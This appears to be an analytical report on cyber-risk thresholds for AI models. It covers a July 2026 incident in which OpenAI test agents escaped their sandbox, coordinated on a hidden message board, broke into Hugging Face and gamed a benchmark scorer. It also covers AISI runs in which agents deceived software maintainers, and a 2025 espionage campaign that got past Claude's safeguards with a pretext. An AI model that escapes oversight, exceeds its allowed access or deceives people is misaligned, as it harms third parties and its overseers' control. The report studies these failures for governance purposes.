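A model that fails within 100 million tokens may succeed with more. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at or with AISI, examined how five models' scores on this simulation changed as the token budget grew. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low score, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. The other three, including Opus 4.6, were still improving when they reached the token limit.

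Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so its zero reflects how far it had got when the evaluators stopped it. It might not have finished even with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, and at that rate a model could use vastly more tokens and still complete only about half the steps.

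Anterola and colleagues make the budget part of the rule because the verdict depends on it. A fixed budget lets outsiders compare companies on equal terms. But attackers choose their own budgets, and a government's hackers can spend far more than a criminal working alone. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models also generally gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A budget limit that was generous for 2025 models could therefore understate what 2027 models can do, just as fixed export limits came to cover ordinary computers.

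Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing the completion rate at several budgets, such as 10 million, 100 million and one billion tokens. The minimum budget for the formal verdict could stay at 100 million. If a model completed the attack only at one billion, its developer would know that the zero completion rate at 100 million did not mean the model was incapable of the attack.

### A line drawn where the known models divide

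The floor separates the six models cleanly, with four below and two above. This was almost certain, because Anterola and colleagues wrote the rule after seeing the results. A rule that flags any model averaging more than 20 steps would produce the same split, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both average 22 and the next best averages 16. So would a rule that flags every model released since April 2026. These rules would classify later models differently, and the six results are no basis for choosing between them.

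Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI and AISI independently recognised an important change in the two models above the threshold. But their judgements were not independent of the simulation, because AISI ran it and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes the result. A better test of the threshold would use judgements from people who assessed how dangerous each model was without seeing its score on "The Last Ones".

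There are also very few cases. Even if the floor had existed before the tests, catching both dangerous models would leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on its miss rate, by the formula used earlier for held-back cases. To test the rule fairly, evaluators would have to apply the July 2026 version, unchanged, to models that came later.

### Two companies in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues use the two models above the proposed threshold to show why companies need a shared one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity under its own framework, so it applied safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the simulation and solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to trigger.

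Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days before the announcement. The earlier version 2.2 had described a worrying ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said the exact threshold and the safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either.

Even without a threshold, Anthropic responded to the danger by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers of risk, though it does not explicitly link them to thresholds. But Anthropic had made no commitment in advance, so it could restrict one model and release the next one widely without breaking any rule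 on cyber capabilities.

Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to add safeguards. But the floor isn't equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold, which a model can reach by automating either attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. According to AISI, completing the simulation shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. A model could therefore reach the floor without meeting the first condition for High. A model that was excellent at finding software flaws but poor at long operations could also meet the second condition without completing the simulation.

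### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its systems. It made this public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers got past Claude's safety features by convincing it that it was running defensive tests for a security company.

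Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, which Jackson and colleagues say included finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and extracting data. The attackers used Anthropic's own product, and outsiders seem to have had no way to check the estimate. The figure is also a share of the operations, not of the difficulty. Choosing the targets might be one decision among thousands and still matter more than most of the others.

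No public account appears to identify the model running inside Claude Code, but the floor would almost certainly not have triggered for any model it could have been. The model must have been available by mid-September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues report that no model from before 2026 completed the simulation. AISI has not published results for every Claude model of that summer, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which came out later, did not complete it. The first model to reach the floor was Mythos Preview, nearly seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

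A model could carry out most of a real attack and still score zero in the simulation. Suppose it has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of the 32 steps, and any failure ends the run. It would complete the whole attack in about 3.4% of runs (0.9^32), and there is about a 70% chance that it would have no completions in ten runs. If a skilled person took over whenever it got stuck, it would need help with only about three steps per attack. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a model can often retry. But the simulation requires a model to work alone, whereas GTG-1002 had people available for the remaining 10–20% of the work.

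Whether the floor missed a dangerous model depends on the floor's purpose. If it is meant to prevent catastrophe, it was right not to trigger, because no public account describes any deaths, or damage on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. However, the harm from espionage is hard to estimate in dollars, and the harm model of Anterola and colleagues relies on an estimate of worldwide damage that excludes stolen intellectual property.

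But Anterola and colleagues say that the lowest threshold doesn't depend on their harm estimates. They justify it as the point where models enter a new stage of ability, on a scale that begins with help in multi-step operations. By September 2025, a real group was running such operations against about 30 organisations, with a model doing most of the work. The threshold missed this case, which it should have caught according to their justification.

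Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. People directed that operation more closely than they did the espionage campaign. The floor would have missed this case too, since no model of that period could complete the simulation.

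Other companies' thresholds classify the two cases differently. Microsoft's High threshold concerns attackers with low to medium skill, which could describe the extortionist but not a state-sponsored group. OpenAI's High threshold isn't limited to a type of attacker and covers models that remove obstacles to carrying out attacks on a larger scale. Both cases could arguably meet it, although nobody outside the investigations knows how well the victims had protected themselves.

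Anterola and colleagues could adapt the floor to attacks that people and models carry out together. Evaluators could let an expert help the model whenever it got stuck and count the interventions. A model that finished the 32 steps with three interventions would be a serious tool for a skilled team, even if it scored 0 in 10 on its own. Opus 4.6 would be a good first model to test, because evaluators can't tell from its average of 16 steps whether it was stopped by one hard obstacle or many.

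### What later models do to the floor

There seem to be no public results on this simulation for models released after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't yet run the fair test described above. The leading models will probably all pass. They already solve nearly all of AISI's shorter exercises. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

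Once every leading model passes, the floor no longer distinguishes among them, and safeguards become the default, as they did at Anthropic for the lower biological threshold. The floor would still be useful for cheaper models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for this simulation, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026.

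Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so requiring safeguards may in practice mean not publishing the weights. A wrong verdict is therefore much more serious than it would be for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can add or lift restrictions later. Ten runs and one completion are weak evidence for an irreversible decision.

AISI expects simulations without defences to become so easy that they no longer separate the strongest models, and it is building harder ones with active monitoring and staff who respond to the attack. Basing the floor on one of these would bring it closer to the well-protected targets in OpenAI's wording. It would also change what the floor means, because a model that completes the undefended attack could easily score zero against a defended network. Evaluators would need to run both simulations on the same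 models for a while. Otherwise, a developer could appear to have made its models safer when only the test had become harder.

The higher rungs may not be reached in order either. Anterola and colleagues consider TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents, to have cleared the rung for autonomous discovery, at least for open-source targets, because its developers report 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. A system like this could skip the 32 steps entirely and still find flaws that attackers exploit on thousands of networks. Evaluators would therefore have to test for discovery even in models that score zero on the lowest rung.

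## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's Critical level

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had rated one of the models against its cyber thresholds about two weeks earlier, so outsiders can use the incident to test those thresholds on a real attack.

### High and Critical

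Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws that the defenders do not yet know about) and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

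At the High level, OpenAI must protect a model against theft and misuse. It must also guard against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that no user asked for, before using the model on a large scale inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

One danger OpenAI lists under High resembles what happened in July. A model that can act alone for long periods might get around sandboxing (running programs in an isolated environment) or monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

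### From the June rating to GPT-6 Cyber

*GPT-5.6 Security* (Pignati, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of its GPT-5.6 models with a system card on 26 June. In that card, OpenAI rated the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in tests it could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, gives the same rating. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, Sol never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

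The other model was a research prototype of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI never intended to release it and does not appear to have published a cyber level for it before or after the incident.

In early July OpenAI was running both models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work. Each agent, a copy of a model working with tools, was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

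From 8 July, agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They found one another on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using other previously unknown flaws and login credentials that its users had exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

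Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, based on new evaluations and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. But OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, so the announcement had much the same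 effect as a precautionary designation. The formal designation followed on 1 September.

OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But on 19 July, after the break-in, agents running another internal model used keys that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems. That model was from the same family as Astra but had different later training.

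OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* still treats the new version of Sol as High. On 5 November OpenAI gave a limited number of approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI rated this model Critical, up from High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### The Critical definition, clause by clause

Both models belong at the High level. The internal model found and exploited useful vulnerabilities without human help, which is one of the examples in OpenAI's definition of High, and Sol was already rated High. The Critical level is harder to apply. The verdicts below concern only what the models did in the incident, and that behavior can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

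| Part of the definition | Internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **First condition:** finds and exploits unknown flaws | Met | Not shown: it reproduced an exploit that another agent had used |
| Of all severity levels | Cannot be settled | Cannot be settled |
| In many systems | Not met: only a handful | Not met |
| Hardened and critical systems | Disputed | Disputed |
| Without human intervention | Met | Met, for the little it did |
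| **Second condition:** devises and executes a whole attack | Met by the group, unclear for one agent | Not shown |
| A novel strategy | Probably met | Not shown |
| Against hardened targets | Disputed | Disputed |
| Given only a high-level goal | Met | Met, for the little it did |

The incident does not meet the first condition, mainly because it involved too few systems to count as "many". The agents found unknown flaws in the package server and in Hugging Face's platform, and one agent took over an application that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the public. It is also doubtful that these systems were "critical". A website for sharing datasets is less critical than a power grid, although OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the targets that concern OpenAI at this level. OpenAI has not published the severity of each flaw, and it is unclear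 whether "all severity levels" means that a model must produce exploits at every level or only be capable of doing so.

OpenAI's work with GPT-6 Cyber is an example of stronger evidence. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. There are many flaws, but they are all in two pieces of software. The researchers also worked with the model, so the figures alone do not establish what it could do without human intervention.

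Whether the internal model met the second condition depends largely on the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI's technical report concluded that agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". If that description is right, OpenAI has come close to stating that its internal model met the Critical definition. But the agents' attack began with credentials that anyone could have found online, so critics could reasonably say the target wasn't hardened. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of this, because a breach is less embarrassing if the target was strong. The definition gives others no standard for deciding whether a target is hardened.

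OpenAI's definition may also not cover the attack, because it refers to "a model" with tools, while the attack involved hundreds of agents running two models. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Most of these concerned ways to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, although one was administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The finding therefore does not settle whether a single agent could have broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to an instance of the internal model, but also describes agents passing credentials and techniques to one another. A lenient reader might treat the message board as one more tool and count the group's achievements.

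In the last clause, somebody gives the model its goal. The agents had the narrow goal of solving their exercises, and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. If anything, that is harder for a model than what the clause describes.

On a literal reading, the internal model did not meet the first Critical condition but may well have met the second. On this evidence, Sol met neither, so the incident does not refute its High rating.

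### Was the threshold too high?

Models that OpenAI had not rated Critical got into a real company's production systems, which is the basis for the argument that OpenAI set its Critical threshold too high. But OpenAI has not published a level for the internal model, so outsiders can't conclude that the model fell below the threshold. It might have met the threshold if someone had applied it.

The amount of harm also matters. No public account of the break-in describes any injuries or a financial loss close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. If Critical is meant for models that could cause harm on that scale, the incident does not show that it should have triggered. But the incident does not rule that out either, because the agents were not trying to do damage. Wijk and colleagues think the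 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Someone with the same access who wanted to cause harm might have done much more damage, though there appears to be no public estimate of how much.

Lowering the Critical threshold would also have a serious drawback, since OpenAI must halt development of any model that reaches it before safeguards exist. The July case points more to a gap between the High and Critical levels. High did not bring enough protection during testing, but halting all development may be excessive for a model like the prototype.

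### Did the measurements understate the models?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has partly accepted this explanation. Constantin reports that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it.

Ordinary evaluations test agents one at a time, but the agents in July pooled their work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that this amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Accurate results from isolated agents on modest budgets could therefore have understated what a large group would do.

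Benchmark scores would not have revealed the attack either. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. The continued attack did not raise their scores. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the agents had failed at hard exercises.

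The evidence that OpenAI mismeasured Sol's ability is weak, though. OpenAI had tested whether Sol could carry out a whole attack by itself and concluded that it could not. In July a Sol agent reproduced an exploit and read some data from one server, but the server blocked its attempts to go further. In the internal model's case, the break-in happened during the tests meant to measure its ability, so its developers may have guessed poorly about that ability before they had finished measuring it.

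### Did the safeguards stop short of internal testing?

OpenAI attributes much of what happened to gaps in its own precautions. It says it had not extended the safeguards of its public models to all internal evaluations, and that its monitoring did not cover the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

OpenAI's framework may not have required safeguards for the internal model. The misuse safeguards at High apply to outside release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and only a few employees used it. The evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI does not specify in its list of thresholds and safeguards whether a test of that size counts as deployment.

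Switching off refusals makes sense in a capability test, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since someone could have watched the agents without changing what they were able to do. OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident to check its new safeguards. Business Today reports that they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, though OpenAI had developed them with that incident in mind.

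This explanation fits Sol best. OpenAI had the level about right and applied it before the incident, but the safeguards it attached did not cover testing, where the danger was. For the internal model, the first problem was probably measurement, since OpenAI left the model unmonitored after judging it less capable than it was. A different wording of Critical would not have helped in either case unless OpenAI had also applied it to models in testing.

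### What the critics add

Critics have focused on how OpenAI responded to earlier warnings, which no threshold governs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. By OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, and the staff decided the run did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server, and the tests resumed two days later.

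OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or its significance. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) credits the company with a detailed report but finds that the report does not settle which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

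Outside verification is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the independent investigation largely excluded the May warnings and the company's handling of them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* calls the terms extremely restrictive and wants AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency for transport accidents, has. Without such access, most of the verdicts in the table above rest on OpenAI's description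 of its own models.

Another criticism of capability thresholds in general is that they leave out how likely a model is to use a capability unasked. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, but OpenAI's cyber levels describe only what a model can do. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that the new models were more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, though they still rarely did. Under the definitions of High and Critical, that finding could not have changed Sol's cyber rating.

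### What anyone could have known before July

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a retrospective test, this bias can lead testers to use evidence that did not exist when the decision was made, or to pick the few warnings that came true from the many more that did not.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. It cited five sets of cyber tests. In one, the security company Irregular found that Sol had discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. In another, AISI found that Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network.

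These results are relevant, and Irregular's in particular bears on the first Critical condition. But Epoch AI wrote after the event and does not date each result, so a tester would have to find out which ones OpenAI had before 26 June. Epoch AI also quotes no forecast from before the break-in. One of the three investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot. That does not contradict Epoch AI, whose claim is about the models' ability and not their choice to attack. The investigators had been studying the agents' behaviour and motives.

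The evidence testers may use depends on which decision they are testing. For Sol's rating on 26 June, they may use the evaluation results OpenAI had by then. For the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, they may also use stronger evidence. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over a server through an unknown flaw in commercial software, because it had reported the flaw to the vendor the day before. This was a working zero-day exploit in a real product, without human intervention. It would not have satisfied a definition that requires such exploits in "many" systems, but it was a reason to rate the internal model formally before running it again.

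In a fair version of this test, outside judges would receive the evidence from each date, mixed with similar files on models that never broke out, and decide which files should have triggered Critical. The mix matters because alarming results may have been common. If ten models had records like Sol's and one of them attacked a company, a threshold low enough to catch that one would have raised nine false alarms. Judges who read only the file on the July models could not tell how common such records were. They should also get no hint of the outcome, which may be hard to arrange for such a famous case.

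Astra's designation can't independently confirm that the Critical level works, because OpenAI's assessors reached their view less than three weeks after learning about the break-in and may have judged Astra's test results more cautiously than they would have in June. The results OpenAI cited may well have been enough on their own to justify the designation.

The incident is also only one case. Even if we count OpenAI's High level as having flagged Sol in advance, the formula for cases caught gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the miss rate, which rules out almost nothing.

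### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which future models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dates from 2023. OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the breach.

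In practice, OpenAI has already added a level. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. The first rule closes the gap that the July agents exposed, because it applies to testing and does not depend on a Critical rating. But it defines the level by comparison with Sol. An outsider cannot tell whether a new model has "Sol capability" without knowing which abilities OpenAI compares, and a model could be weaker than Sol at most tasks but better at escaping from a sandbox.

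eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* considers the bigger test to be whether the next framework makes these emergency measures permanent. A revised text would also have to settle the points on which the July case could not be decided. OpenAI could state what makes a target hardened, whether a group of cooperating agents counts as one model, and whether a large evaluation counts as internal deployment.

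It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The latest one that is easy to find is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace it, because OpenAI wrote there that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The November reports on GPT-6 Cyber refer only to OpenAI's safety framework, without giving a version. If OpenAI changed the definition between September and November, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber may have reached different thresholds with the same name.

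## Near misses in nuclear regulation and in AI testing

A single case such as the Hugging Face break-in reveals little about how often a threshold misses. Nuclear regulators have faced the same shortage of cases for decades. Since the late 1960s, only one accident has severely damaged the core of an American power reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore checks its estimates of accident risk largely against near misses, which it calls precursors.

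### Why the programme began

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk of accidents at American commercial reactors by listing chains of failures that could damage a core and multiplying the probabilities along each chain. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 wanted the regulator to compare such calculations with events at real plants and to analyse precursors as they appeared. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the official inquiry into Three Mile Island then called for the same work across the industry. The programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident.

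One event on its list closely resembles the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core overheated. The NRC estimates that the 1977 event had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Dozens of other events from the 1970s score as high or higher, so that score would not have singled it out as a warning.

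### How an event gets its score

Plant owners must report serious faults and many kinds of unplanned shutdown. A contractor reads the reports and discards about 85% of them, and NRC's analysts examine the rest, if necessary with a computer model of the plant concerned. They calculate one of two probabilities:

- If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, the analysts take that as given and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage.
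- If equipment was broken but nothing set off an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water about once a year and has two backup pumps. Inspectors find that one pump has been broken for a month. The chance of losing the normal supply in that month was about one in 12. If the other pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, the fault created roughly a one-in-12,000 chance of core damage, or 8 × 10^-5.

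NRC counts an event as a precursor at one in a million (10^-6) and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000 (10^-3), so the invented pump failure is a precursor but not a significant one. NRC may use a higher precursor cut-off for events that shut a reactor down, because routine shutdowns would otherwise fill the list. A second analyst checks each result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a precursor. NRC reports significant precursors to Congress and has a target of zero a year.

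### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent significant precursor on the 2024 list also occurred at Davis-Besse, which appears on the list seven times. In early 2002 workers found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel near a cracked nozzle. The lid had held, so analysts calculated how much the fault had raised the probability of core damage.

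They included other faults that were discovered on different dates. If the lid had failed, the emergency pumps would eventually have had to recirculate water from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building. Debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating.

The combined score was 6 × 10^-3, or about one in 170. To use invented figures, a 3% chance of the lid failing and a 20% chance of emergency cooling then failing would give that score. If a clear screen and sound pumps had reduced the chance of cooling failure to one in 1,000, the same corroded lid would have scored only 3 × 10^-5. The precursor programme therefore scores all the faults present at the same time together, whereas another NRC procedure assesses each of the owner's failings separately.

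### An accident rate from one accident

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, published the programme's first results. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. From these they estimated that severe core damage occurred between 17 and 45 times per 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

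The simplest way to turn the scores into a rate is to add them up and divide by the years of operation. An accident that happened, such as Three Mile Island, counts as 1. On the NRC's current list, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle, scores 0.4. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco scores 0.3. The other significant events of the period add about 0.3 in total. The sum is about two expected accidents, half of which comes from Three Mile Island.

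The near misses doubled the evidence, but most of the added evidence came from two events. The director of the centre that did the work warned in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

### The industry says thirty times too high

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, replied in September 1982 that the estimate was too high by a factor of thirty. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal NRC memo (Minogue 1983), explains how INPO's calculation differed. INPO counted reactor-years into 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, which automatically lowers the rate. It also counted the benefit of improvements that plants were making because of past accidents. INPO also objected that the study used generic diagrams that did not match real equipment, made too little allowance for operators improvising,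 and included some irrelevant failures.

The improvements affect how dangerous the plants would be in future, but the study was about the 1970s. The objections about equipment and operators do apply to that period. After considering the reviews, the NRC's contractors lowered their estimate by about a quarter.

| Estimate | Period | Severe accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1982 | 1969–79 | 17–45 |
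| INPO, implied by its factor of thirty | 1969–82, with credit for improvements | 0.6–1.5 |
| NRC's contractors, after the reviews | 1969–79 | 13–35 |
| Preliminary follow-up, 1983 | 1980–81 | 2.5 |
| Final follow-up | 1980–81 | 1.6 |

The final follow-up figure comes from Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, which puts the rate for the earlier period at 23 per 10,000 reactor-years. The new rate was close to INPO's, but that does not show INPO was right about the 1970s, because plants had begun to change their equipment and procedures after the accident. One accident in 1969–79 is roughly 23 per 10,000 reactor-years. If the true rate had been a thirtieth of that, the chance of any accident in the period would have been only about 3%.

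The decades since then provide a better test. About 100 American reactors have run for some 40 years, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, without another such accident. At the old rate of 23 per 10,000, about nine accidents would be expected, and the chance of none would be about one in 10,000. At 1.6 per 10,000, the chance of none is slightly better than even. The rate of the 1970s clearly did not last, but the record is consistent with both the follow-up estimate and INPO's lower one.

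When Minogue left Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco out of the precursor estimate for the 1970s, he found it consistent with published risk assessments, which averaged about 3 per 10,000. He assumed that the repairs made after those events had worked. But the three events account for about 85% of the total score. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by dropping an incident from its test cases once it had fixed the immediate cause.

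The size of the improvement after 1979 is uncertain. The 1984 follow-up study, also called *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, reported decreases but could not conclude that all of them were statistically significant. The number of precursors scoring at least one in a million later fell from 33 in 1987 to five in 1997, but Sattison warns against inferring a trend from the reports because the NRC kept changing its selection criteria and models.

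Minogue trusted the programme's ranking of events most and its accident rate least. Calculations depend more on extrapolation and less on observation as they get closer to core damage.

### AISI's 122 runs

AI developers and testers also have near misses, but they rarely publish how many tests ran without one. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, is an exception. In late July, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. The team stopped the tests within about an hour, and AISI then reviewed all 122 runs.

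In ten of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The rate differed greatly between models. AISI attributes two actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs.

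| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals are too narrow because their calculation treats the runs as independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them, so one run could affect later ones. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 18%.

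The 8% applies to this mix of models under these conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. The task was hard, and some prompts gave the false impression that the agent could not succeed within the intended limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The rate also depends heavily on which models are included, and without Mythos 5 it would have been one run in 79.

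AISI also examined this batch because one of the runs in it had set off an alarm. Such a batch tends to have a higher rate of incidents than AISI's tests in general. But earlier batches may contain incidents that nobody noticed, and AISI is now auditing them. The nuclear study had a similar bias, because the period it covered ended in the year of the accident.

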